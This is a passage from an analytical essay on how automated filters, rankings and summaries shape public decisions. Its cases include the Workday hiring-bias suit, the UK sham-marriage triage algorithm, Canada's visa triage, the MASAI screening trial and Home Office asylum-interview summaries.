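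Even if she read 120 rejected petitions and found none that deserved action, the office could only conclude with 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than about 20 deserving petitions a week. An audit of just ten files that finds no mistakes is almost no evidence that the filter rarely misses deserving petitions.

A small permanent audit is more practical. If the officer reserves five of her 50 weekly places for rejected petitions, she will have reviewed 120 of them in 24 weeks and can expect to find about three deserving ones. If she finds exactly three, a standard 95% interval puts the error rate between about 0.5% and 7%, or between 4 and 57 missed petitions in an average week. The filter's recall would then be between 58% and 95%. That range is still wide, but it is much narrower than 9% to 100%, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the rejected petitions resemble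 the others. The audit does require the filter and the mix of petitions to stay much the same for half a year.

The five places used for the audit would have held four deserving petitions at the average precision of her usual files, whereas five random rejected files contain one about every eight weeks. The office gives up known successes now to find out whether its filter works. It could lose fewer by drawing more files from just below the threshold, where mistakes are probably most common, but it would then be slow to discover a kind of deserving petition that the software scores very low.

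### Filters that explore

A random audit is as likely to select a hopeless case as an uncertain one. The economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman proposed a more selective approach in *Hiring as Exploration*, a 2020 working paper. They treat hiring as having two aims, interviewing applicants who look good on past evidence (exploitation) and learning about kinds of applicants the firm has rarely tried (exploration). A conventional screening program serves only the first aim.

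Their alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty. In a simple form, an applicant's score is

predicted success + k × uncertainty,

where k sets how much the firm will pay to learn. Suppose that one applicant has a predicted chance of success of 30% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 25% with an uncertainty of 10, because the firm has seldom interviewed anyone with a similar background. With k = 1 the scores are 32 and 35, so the second applicant gets the interview. The firm then learns how that interview went. As it interviews more people like her, the uncertainty shrinks and so does the bonus, and such applicants keep getting interviews only if they do well.

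Li and her co-authors tested this on past applications for professional jobs at a large American company. They estimated that the exploring algorithm would have chosen interviewees who were more diverse and more likely to be hired than those the company chose. A conventional algorithm also improved the hiring rate, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The company apparently could have reached candidates its filter overlooked without giving up quality, although people often assume that a firm has to sacrifice some quality to do so.

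The test was retrospective, and it faced the selective-labels problem because the company had hiring outcomes only for people it had interviewed. It also measured quality mainly by whether an applicant received and accepted an offer, so any prejudice among the company's interviewers was built into the measure. A later paper, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, notes that missing outcomes are a more serious problem for such comparisons when the human decision-maker saw information that the algorithm didn't have. For some error measures, the data then give only a range for how well the algorithm would have done.

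### *Mobley v. Workday*

For years, employers have used software to shorten lists of applicants. Ajunwa, a law professor, points out in *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons* that an unknown job seeker could once meet a manager and make their case, whereas automated systems now dismiss most applicants before any manager hears from them. Ajunwa wants the law to require audits of these systems and set rules for keeping records. Without these measures, an applicant who suspects a filter rejected them has very little evidence.

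Derek Mobley is one such applicant. He is Black and over 40 and has a disability, and he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and got none of them. Financial Express's *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'* reports that one rejection arrived at about that time on a weekend morning. He began to think that no person had read his application. The hour doesn't prove that an AI system rejected him, since an employer could have scheduled its emails or used a simple eligibility question. In February 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in federal court in California.

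The plaintiffs, who now include several other applicants, allege that Workday's tools screen people out in ways that disadvantage them by race, sex, age and disability. Part of the argument concerns indirect signs, and Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) gives the example of employment gaps, which can count against people who have been ill. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists three disputed features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might reconsider. As described, these features score applications and suggest candidates, and whether they also filter people out depends on what each employer does with low scores.

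Workday denies the claims. Its spokesperson told ITPro (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*) that its tools don't make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control and that the technology uses only job qualifications. The employers are not the defendants, so this account of what they decide comes mainly from the vendor.

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin let a discrimination case against Workday proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent, although the company doesn't formally hire anyone for its customers. She rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing supported the claim that it recruited candidates. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that she found it plausible that customers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. *EEOC-Initiated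 Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, adds that she ruled this way partly to avoid loopholes in liability. If an employer could hand screening to a vendor the law didn't reach, nobody might be liable for a discriminatory filter.

This reasoning comes close to the distinction between formal and effective authority, since it depends on who performs the function, not who signs. The judge ruled on whether the allegations, if true, would be enough for the case to proceed, and did not find that Workday's software had rejected anyone. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* reports that she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it.

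In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join an age claim. She accepted that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a common policy of using Workday's system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). Workday had told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). That figure includes rejections in which Workday's AI features may have played no part. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss most of an amended complaint, and in September the plaintiffs asked her to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants.

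Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked her to break up the age group as well. It argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. It also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports Workday's claim that most customers never used the skills-matching feature.

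Workday may be right about many of these people. The argument also shows how hard it is to contest a filter from outside, because an applicant who is rejected or hears nothing usually can't tell whether software scored her. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from the other side contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications anywhere end in one of those two ways. A useful comparison would need the rates at which similar applicants of different ages got through at each kind of employer.

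Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of mid-November 2026, no court has decided whether the software discriminated or how many applicants it screened.

### Sorting proposed marriages

A tool that selects cases for scrutiny can be just as hard to examine. In the UK, registrars must refer a proposed marriage or civil partnership to the Home Office, the interior ministry, when a partner lacks a secure immigration status or can't prove an exemption. The Home Office wants to find sham marriages, which people enter to get around immigration rules. Public Law Project's *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision making in the Home Office* reports that an algorithm has rated these referrals red or green since at least April 2019.

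Green means the Home Office does not want to investigate at that time, and the couple's notice period runs as normal. Red means the couple needs to be investigated. Couples under investigation wait longer and must provide more information, and Public Law Project's *Written evidence (NTL0046)* says they often face an interview and home visits. If they refuse to cooperate, they are unlikely to get permission to marry. According to *The Home Office Laboratory*, over twelve months in 2019 and 2020 officials investigated 1,299 couples, about 8% of the 16,600 proposed marriages reported to them in which a partner was not a European national.

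The tool is a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, each built from a different sample of past data. The Home Office's equality assessment, quoted in the Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024), says the most powerful inputs concern how the couple interact, as the registrar observed and recorded it. The number of flights they have taken together is also important. The model also uses the age difference between them in days, but not nationality.

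The share of couples rated red nevertheless differs by nationality. In evidence to the First-tier Tribunal in *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2023), the legal scholar Joseph Tomlinson read the rates from an incompletely labelled Home Office graph. Between 20% and 25% of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner were rated red, compared with about 15% for Pakistani and 10% for Indian nationals. This could be because sham marriages are more common among some nationalities, or it could come from the data.

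Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the tribunal how the data could produce disparities between nationalities. The Home Office developed the model from the outcomes of past cases. If investigators had looked harder at certain nationalities, they would have found more shams there, and the records would seem to confirm their suspicion. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 couples each contain 50 sham marriages, and officials investigate 300 couples at random from the first group and 100 from the second. They will find about 15 shams in the first group and 5 in the second. If the training data count every uninvestigated couple as genuine, the first group looks three times as risky, although the true rates are identical. A model trained on these records would send more couples from the first group to investigators, whose findings would again seem to support the model. Foxglove, a campaign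 group, raised the same concern about the Home Office's visa tool (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2021).

Binns said he couldn't tell which biases were present. The direct test would be to investigate randomly chosen green couples as thoroughly as red ones. But this would put mostly genuine couples through interviews and home visits without any grounds for suspicion. Random checks are much easier to justify when a filter screens petitions for a benefit, because a petitioner can only gain from having an officer read a rejected file.

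Officials review couples whom the algorithm rates red, though it took campaigners some time to establish this. The equality assessment suggested that some investigations began without such a review. Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* argued in 2023 that this would be unlawful, because the Home Secretary would have left to a machine a decision that the law gives to her. In correspondence early that year, the Home Office said that manual review of every red referral had been mandatory since "at least the end of 2021", according to Legal Action Group. How much protection this gives depends on how often reviewers change a red rating to green, and on whether the rating influences their judgement.

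The charity had first asked for information in November 2020. The Home Office confirmed that the model existed but blacked out its eight criteria, and later released two of them, shared travel and age difference. It argued that organised criminals could use the rest to coach couples. Tomlinson replied that people could in principle also manipulate some of the criteria already disclosed, and that officials should assess the risk for each criterion separately. The First-tier Tribunal sided with the Home Office in 2023, although it accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination", and the Upper Tribunal dismissed a further appeal in February 2024. The 2023 correspondence showed that the model by then used six criteria instead of eight. The Home Office didn't tell the charity when or why it had changed them, or whether it still used the two it had disclosed.

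## Ranking and which cases are seen first

A ranking seems less harsh than a filter because it keeps every file in the system. How much this helps the people at the bottom depends on how many files the official can read and how quickly new ones arrive.

### When a queue amounts to a rejection

Suppose the petition office stops closing unread petitions and leaves them in a queue. Each week 200 petitions pass the filter and the officer reads 50, so the backlog grows by 150 a week. After a year, 7,800 petitions are still unread, although nobody has rejected them.

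If the officer reads petitions in the order they arrived, everyone eventually gets an answer. But someone who files a petition after n weeks has 150n petitions ahead of her and waits 3n weeks, so someone who files after a year waits three years.

Things go differently if the officer always takes the highest-scoring petition. A petition then has to wait for every better one, including those that haven't arrived yet. If at least 50 better petitions arrive every week, its turn never comes. With λ petitions joining the queue each week and c places for reading, the officer only ever reaches the top

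c/λ = 50/200 = 25%.

The other 75% wait indefinitely. In a quiet week she may get to a petition just below the line, but not to one far below it. On the earlier figures, 40 deserving petitions a week are among those left waiting, the same number as when unread petitions lapsed. The queue has a cutoff like any filter, and it moves with staffing. If illness cut the officer's reading to 40 petitions a week, only the top 20% would have a chance of being read.

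Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, proposes software for distributing humanitarian aid that "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. The software ranks households and plans within a budget. A person sets the weights behind the scores, reviews the queue and can veto its choices. So far Nowak has trained the model only on a synthetic population. The rule against rejection could fail to protect people low in the queue when money is short. Nowak reports that humanitarian appeals for 2025 received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion requested. If a queue had money for a quarter of the people in it, the rest would get nothing even though the software had rejected no one.

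The rule preserves the files, so a person can still pull one out, and an office that later hires more readers can go back to the rest. If the petition office could read all 200 petitions a week, the ranking would affect only how long people waited. When the office can't keep up, though, a petitioner may be worse off in the queue than refused, because someone who is refused can contest the decision or look for help elsewhere, while someone still waiting has no reason to do either.

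An office could add points for every week a petition has waited, so that older petitions rise to the top. Every petition would eventually be read, but the backlog would still grow by 150 a week because changing the order doesn't give the office more time to read. Nowak's rule would be more honest if it set a maximum wait and treated any petition that exceeded it as refused, with a person required to sign and explain the refusal.

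### Waiting as a harm

Ranking also matters when an official reads every case. If 200 petitions arrive at once and the official works through them in four weeks, the average petitioner gets an answer in week 2.5 whatever the order. The ranking only changes who waits one week and who waits four.

Ranking cases is useful if the urgent ones go first. But a score for merit or simplicity doesn't measure urgency, so a strong petition from someone who could easily wait may go ahead of a doubtful one from someone who faces eviction within days. The office's records won't show the harm caused by the delay, because a visa that arrives too late for a wedding is still counted as an approval.

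*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples of this from applicants for Canadian visitor visas who discuss their cases on Reddit. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her before her November due date. Their first applications had failed, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. Others compared official processing times, which one poster said had risen from around 210 days to more than 390.

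The Canadian government assessed its visa-sorting software as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, on the grounds that it only sorts applications, automates only positive findings and follows the law. Das and colleagues object that such assessments neglect time as a source of harm. Their objection is supported by how queues work, since moving some applications ahead makes others wait longer. But the posts complaining about waits cannot show how much of the waiting the software caused, because a surge in applications would have produced the same complaints.

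### Who reads the file, and where it stands in the list

A ranking often determines which official reviews a file as well as when. Suppose one unit checks applications quickly and finds disqualifying problems in 5 out of 100. Another unit telephones employers and asks for bank records, and it finds such problems in 15 out of 100 similar applications. An applicant whom the software sends to the second unit is three times as likely to be refused, although her application is no worse.

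The additional refusals may all be correct. The stricter unit may also have more experience with difficult cases, which can help an applicant whose circumstances are unusual. But, as with the Home Office's marriage investigations, the office can't tell from the results whether the software was right to send the stricter unit those files. To find out, it would have to swap some files between the units at random.

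Position within a single official's list is easier to study, though the best experiment comes from hotel bookings. Travel websites normally put popular hotels at the top, so frequent bookings of those hotels prove little about the effect of position. The travel company Expedia avoided this problem by showing some customers hotels in random order. Raluca Ursu (2018) analysed the results in *The Power of Rankings* and found that customers were more likely to click on hotels higher in the list. Once they had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. Ursu estimated that the average effect of one position was equivalent to a $1.92 difference in price.

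If officials behave similarly, a high position gets a file opened but doesn't make it look better. That would be less of a problem for an office that reads every file than for one that doesn't. Officials have duties that hotel customers lack, but order affects professional readers too. Feenberg and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in an order unrelated to their quality. The paper at the top was about 30% more likely to attract views, downloads and citations. An office could easily reduce this effect by shuffling files whose scores are nearly equal.

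### Canada's visitor visas

In 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India. It then extended the system to all visitor-visa applications from outside Canada, and said the system had already helped process more than a million applications (IRCC, 2022).

An officer has to settle two matters before granting a visa. Eligibility means that the applicant meets the requirements for a visit, including that she is likely to leave on time. Admissibility concerns security, criminal record, health and similar grounds for keeping someone out. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, interviewed officials about the Chinese and Indian pilot, although most of the 198 people she contacted declined to take part. The process she describes has four steps:

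1. Rules that experienced officers wrote pick out complex applications, such as those with a possible security problem, and send them to an officer for ordinary processing.
2. A model sorts the remaining applications into three tiers.
3. In Tier 1, which holds the simplest cases, the software approves eligibility. A typical example is a returning visitor with a good travel history. Officers decide eligibility themselves in Tiers 2 and 3, the cases of medium and high complexity.
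4. An officer checks every applicant's admissibility and makes the final decision.

The model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the application. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration* explains that analysts used a program to search past applications for combinations of characteristics that reliably went with the same outcome. The National Research Council, a government research body, reviewed the model and suggested trying more complicated methods, but IRCC kept the decision tree because people could understand it.

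The software never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. In Tier 1, however, it settles eligibility for most applicants, and during the pilot officers were told not to reopen that question unless new information came up. A director general, a senior manager, had approved the officers' rules and became the decision-maker of record for all these approvals. A person therefore kept formal authority over eligibility, but exercised it by approving a set of rules and never looked at the individual files. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* now says that, with a similar tool for people already in Canada, officers can overturn an eligibility decision during their own review.

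IRCC also checked the model by giving officers 10% of Tier 1 applications each day for a full review, without telling them that the model had approved eligibility. Nalbandian reports that the officers agreed with the model 99% of the time from the launch until February 2020. This is strong evidence that the model rarely approved eligibility when an officer would not have. It doesn't show whether the model hurt applicants by placing them in Tier 2 or 3 when they would have done better in Tier 1. Testing that would require giving officers otherwise similar files with and without the sorting.

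According to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues examined, officers do not learn the rules that sort or approve applications, and they receive no information about the system's analysis. This should limit automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it, because officers can't defer to a high-risk score they never see.

An officer can still draw some conclusions from the files that reach her. Suppose 1,000 applications arrive in a day, 400 of them go into Tier 1, and 40 of those go to officers for the blind check. The officers then review eligibility for 640 applicants, about 6% of whom the software has approved. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 applicants should be refused, none of them in Tier 1. Officers who used to refuse one applicant in five now refuse almost one in three. A borderline applicant may look worse to an officer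 who has spent the morning refusing people, even if the applicant's file carries no label. Keeping the rules from officers also makes them less likely to notice the kinds of mistake the software makes, because they don't know why it approved a file.

IRCC's inventory, *Uses of technology across the department*, lists automatic approval of eligibility separately from the assignment of files to officers. Tools that neither make nor recommend a decision don't require an impact assessment, and the software that assigns study-permit applications has none. IRCC says that such tools match files to officers' expertise "without influencing their decisions", but offers no measurements to support this. The exemption depends on that claim, and the department ought to test it because routing can affect refusal rates.

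The clearest benefit is speed. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, says the system allows eligibility assessments of simple files to go 87% faster. The department expects officers to spend the time they save on harder cases, which would help applicants in the other tiers too, but it gives no figure for those tiers. Das and colleagues argue that the gains go mostly to people whose applications were already straightforward, but they infer this from the system's design and did not measure waiting times by tier.

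In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed says internal figures suggest that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary-residence application. If that is right, officers still spend little time reading the average application, despite the time saved on simple files. However, the average presumably includes many simple files, and officers also use Chinook, a separate tool that condenses applications into a spreadsheet.

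Das and colleagues studied applicants by comparing the government's assessment and the research council's review with 3,227 Reddit posts. The paper's title comes from a post about a friend who wanted a transit visa for a four-hour layover. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and an officer refused him partly for lack of money. Posters used such stories to try to work out how much money was enough, whether a US visa would speed things up, and whether nationality mattered. The government's reviewers had praised the model as clear and well documented, but applicants couldn't see its rules because IRCC keeps them internal to prevent fraud.

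Only about 5% of the posts belonged to topics specific to visitor visas. People who post about their applications on Reddit are not a random sample, and they could not tell whether the software had affected their cases. The study is therefore good evidence of how little applicants know, but weak evidence of how the sorting affected them. Yameena Ansari, another lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge their classification, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether the software played a part. The outlet adds that there has been no independent review of whether the system produces uneven results comparable to the one a parliamentary committee carried out in 2022 for study permits from French-speaking Africa.

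### What PretorIA does

Colombia's Constitutional Court receives roughly 4,500 *tutela* cases every day. Reading them for one minute each would take 75 hours.

The Court's software, PretorIA, grew out of interest in Prometea, an earlier Argentine system. Derechos Digitales lists it as a project in testing from July 2020. Besides labelling rulings, PretorIA produces a summary card showing which of the Court's categories appear in a ruling, and statistics that can reveal recurring themes across cases. As described, it doesn't score cases by merit, put them in order or recommend any for review.

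Two justices still choose the rulings for review under Decree 2591 of 1991, which governs *tutela* cases. They do so at their own discretion and don't have to give reasons. Any justice, or the national ombudsman, can ask the Court to take up a case that those two have left out, and the software has no part in either power.

PretorIA can still affect which cases the justices see. If staff search for a category and read the matching cases first, a ruling that PretorIA failed to label falls behind the others, as if it had received a low score. The effect depends on how often the software misses a category, how much the staff rely on the cards, and how cases were read before. The justices never read all the cases themselves, and much of the first reading fell to young and inexperienced clerks, who could also overlook things. Labels that apply the same categories to every ruling might well be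 an improvement, particularly if staff also read a random sample of unlabelled cases.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for ranking comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues tested whether an AI score could be used to identify which mammograms need both readers. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022.

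In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images without AI. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10, roughly the riskiest tenth. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images.

Hernström and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Digital Health*) reported the cancers found at screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026, *The Lancet*) reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Interval cancers include those that the radiologists missed, so they are the closest thing to a count of the filter's mistakes.

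| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Sensitivity here corresponds to recall, because it is the share of screening-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening.

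The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not establish that the method prevents interval cancers. The researchers had set out to show that the AI-supported method was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly met that standard. The trial also can't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the marks on the images, which may have helped radiologists notice tumours they would otherwise have missed. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and the other 23 had not spread into surrounding tissue.

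Even so, few administrative systems have evidence of this quality, and the trial had two advantages that the visa and court cases lack. One is that a radiologist read every woman's images, so a woman with a low score had one reader instead of two. If the petition office did the same, the officer would read all 200 petitions that pass the filter and a colleague would reread the top 20, making 220 readings a week in an office that can manage 50. MASAI supports using a score to decide who gets a second reading, but it did not test using one to decide who gets a first. Canada's system is closer to the trial's because an officer handles every application, but in Tier 1 usually no officer assesses eligibility.

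The other advantage is that the researchers could learn the outcome for both groups. A missed tumour is often found within a couple of years, however the software assessed the image. By contrast, nobody finds out whether a refused visitor would have gone home on time, so IRCC's blind check measures agreement between the software and officers, who may share the same mistakes. It is also unknown what the justices of the Colombian Court would have decided about a *tutela* ruling that was not selected.

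A second radiologist mainly looks for disease that the woman would want treated, while a closer look at a visa application may only produce grounds to refuse it. IRCC could still borrow the trial's design by sending a random share of applications to officers unsorted. It could then measure how much the sorting changes waiting times and refusal rates, and for which nationalities, though it would not learn which refusals were mistaken.

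## Summaries that officials read instead of the file

An official may read little of a case file even after the case has passed every filter and reached the top of the queue. If she works from a summary, her decision depends on what another person or a program took from the file.

### Uncertainty absorption

In their 1958 book *Organizations*, the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon described the problem that arises when someone close to the facts passes on their conclusion without the evidence. They called this *uncertainty absorption*, because the reader gets a definite statement without the doubts behind it.

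Suppose a clerk examines ten identity documents, thinks each is 70% likely to be genuine, and writes "genuine" beside all ten. If his estimates are accurate, about three are forged. The official who receives the list doesn't know this, and even if the clerk told her, she couldn't pick out the forgeries without examining the documents herself. March and Simon thought that people who condense evidence gain influence because their colleagues treat the conclusions as facts.

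No large organisation could function if everyone passed on everything they had seen. But an official who has just read a clear summary may believe that she knows the case, a risk that Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out. Their principal knows when she has failed to learn about the projects, so when she approves a proposal she knows that she is relying on her subordinate.

### What a summary can change

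In a hypothetical asylum interview, a shopkeeper says that militiamen demanded money from him in March, and he paid. In April they beat his brother, and the police told him to drop the matter. In May he moved to his aunt's flat in the capital. Two weeks later one of the men phoned him there and named the street, and he left the country.

A summary might read: "The claimant paid money to a militia, which later assaulted his brother. He moved to the capital and stayed with an aunt before leaving the country." All of this is true. But an asylum claim can fail if the claimant could have lived safely elsewhere in his country, and the summary omits the phone call, his best evidence that he couldn't. It also omits the police's answer, which bears on whether the state would protect him.

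Emphasis and order also affect how an official sees the case. A summary that focuses on the money makes it look like ordinary extortion, and one that mentions the move before the beating may suggest that the man left before anyone was hurt. A language model can also add a false detail. If it wrongly dates the move to June, an official who compares the summary with the man's written statement may think the man has contradicted himself.

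A false detail is easier to catch than an omission because it appears in the summary. The official can check the sentence about June against the transcript. Nothing in the summary points her to the missing phone call, so she has to read the whole transcript to find it. References to the transcript would make false details quicker to check, but they wouldn't help with omissions, because a missing fact has no reference.

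### The Home Office pilot

The UK Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 briefing by the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Johari (2026) argues that a generative model reconstructs testimony, whereas a search tool retrieves it, so the summary also depends on the model's training data and the wording of its instructions.

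The department tried the tool in 2024 in two units that were available to take part. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers used summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, and 15 worked without them in each. Together they logged 429 cases.

Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. Quality reviewers sampled decisions from both groups, upheld a similar share of each, and attributed none of the faulty decisions to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the summaries had not affected decision quality.

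A serious weakness of this conclusion is that technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The reviewers therefore compared ordinary decisions with decisions based on summaries that had already been checked. The pilot provides no evidence about what happens when a caseworker receives one of the bad summaries.

None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed afterwards thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But a caseworker who doesn't know about the phone call can't report that its absence from the summary influenced her. In the survey, 42% of respondents said the tool gave them the right amount of information, and the department reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in it. The survey results are based on 26 responses, so 23% would be six people.

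The summaries also lacked references to the transcript. The designers left these out of the pilot to keep the tool simple. Some caseworkers said the omission limited the time they saved. A companion tool, which searches the department's guidance on conditions in other countries, does provide references, and caseworkers must still open the full document.

### The 45 failed summaries

The Open Rights Group says the tool was rolled out to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. According to a ministerial answer of 20 April, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the tool was not yet in operational use. If both accounts are right, the rollout must have come late in the month.

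The figure of 45 failures comes from the Home Office. With the help of two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, the Open Rights Group spent six months gathering information about the tool and obtained answers to written parliamentary questions, two letters from ministers and replies to freedom-of-information requests. The replies show that the department's specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 passed and 45, or 22%, failed. The remaining 19 are unexplained.

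Illingworth also quotes the department as saying that a summary fails if specialists judge it not useful for getting oriented in the case, or if they score its factual consistency at 2 or below. The marking form has three other criteria, including relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score alone can't fail a summary. The shopkeeper's summary could therefore pass, since it contains no false statement and gives a caseworker a rough idea of the case. A specialist might still judge it not useful because it leaves out the phone call, but the rules don't require her to.

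Summaries that fail or raise a concern go to a second review. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 30 of the 56 summaries at this stage also failed, which is 15% of the original 203. The Open Rights Group calls both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

The two checks are hard to compare because they used different tests. The pilot's specialists also removed summaries with missing information, which doesn't count as a failure in itself under the later rules. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the 95% interval is roughly 17% to 28% for the first review and 11% to 20% for the second. The results suggest that at least one summary in ten is unfit for use by the department's own standards, which are lenient about omissions, but they don't show that the tool has become worse since the pilot. A newer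 model might do better, but someone would have to test it on asylum interviews and count the omissions.

The Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only about 0.3% of the summaries. This assumes about 70,000 cases in the period, an estimate used because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A random sample of 203 is large enough to give a fair idea of the failure rate, even if it is a tiny fraction of the total. But checking the sample does almost nothing for individual claimants. If the tool did produce 70,000 summaries, roughly 10,000 to 15,000 would fail the department's test, and almost all of those would reach a caseworker unchecked.

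Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which Illingworth found had received seven reports in four months. The department can't tell from those reports whether caseworkers spotted many more mistakes and worked around them without writing in, or didn't notice them.

### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The government's main answer is that a bad summary shouldn't matter, because the caseworker also reads the original. Norris (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum*, that caseworkers can't use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Quality checks assess whether caseworkers considered all the documents submitted. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* reports that, after further criticism in October, the Home Office repeated that trained specialists make the decisions and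 promised to publish updated results.

Illingworth sees a contradiction here. The tool saves 23 minutes of reading the transcript, so in his view it saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This goes too far, because caseworkers in the pilot still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, long enough to read most of them in full. Someone who already knows the outline of a story reads faster, and someone who returns to a case after a few weeks may need only a reminder. Several caseworkers described the summary as a refresher.

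The time data can't rule out skimming either. A caseworker may spend 49 minutes on the pages the summary led her to expect and skim the one with the phone call. The department could test this by giving some caseworkers summaries with an important fact removed and recording how many mention that fact in their decisions. It would need to use closed cases so that the test didn't harm any claimants.

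The shopkeeper would notice the omission at once. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they don't see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August that claimants are "not specifically told" about the use of AI. Showing them the summary would take some time and lead to some disputes, but they are best placed to find what is missing.

The time saved in the pilot has not led to an obvious improvement in the system as a whole. The Electronic Immigration Network reports the Open Rights Group's calculation that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Changes in staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain both figures, so they aren't evidence that the tool slows caseworkers down.

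If the shopkeeper appeals, his evidence may go through a language model again. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot for case outlines, timelines and summaries of the evidence, but not for analysis. If both models tend to drop the same kind of detail, the second reading protects him less than an independent one would. Judges can also use Copilot to check a decision against summaries of the evidence and find points missing from the decision. That is a better use of the technology, though it depends on the summaries being complete.

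### Chinook

A summary can have these effects without any AI. Since 2018, Canadian immigration officers have used Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel, to condense visa applications. According to Das and colleagues, lawyers and advocates have complained that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information without reviewing the full application, and that refusals were "very generic" and had little to do with the evidence applicants had sent.

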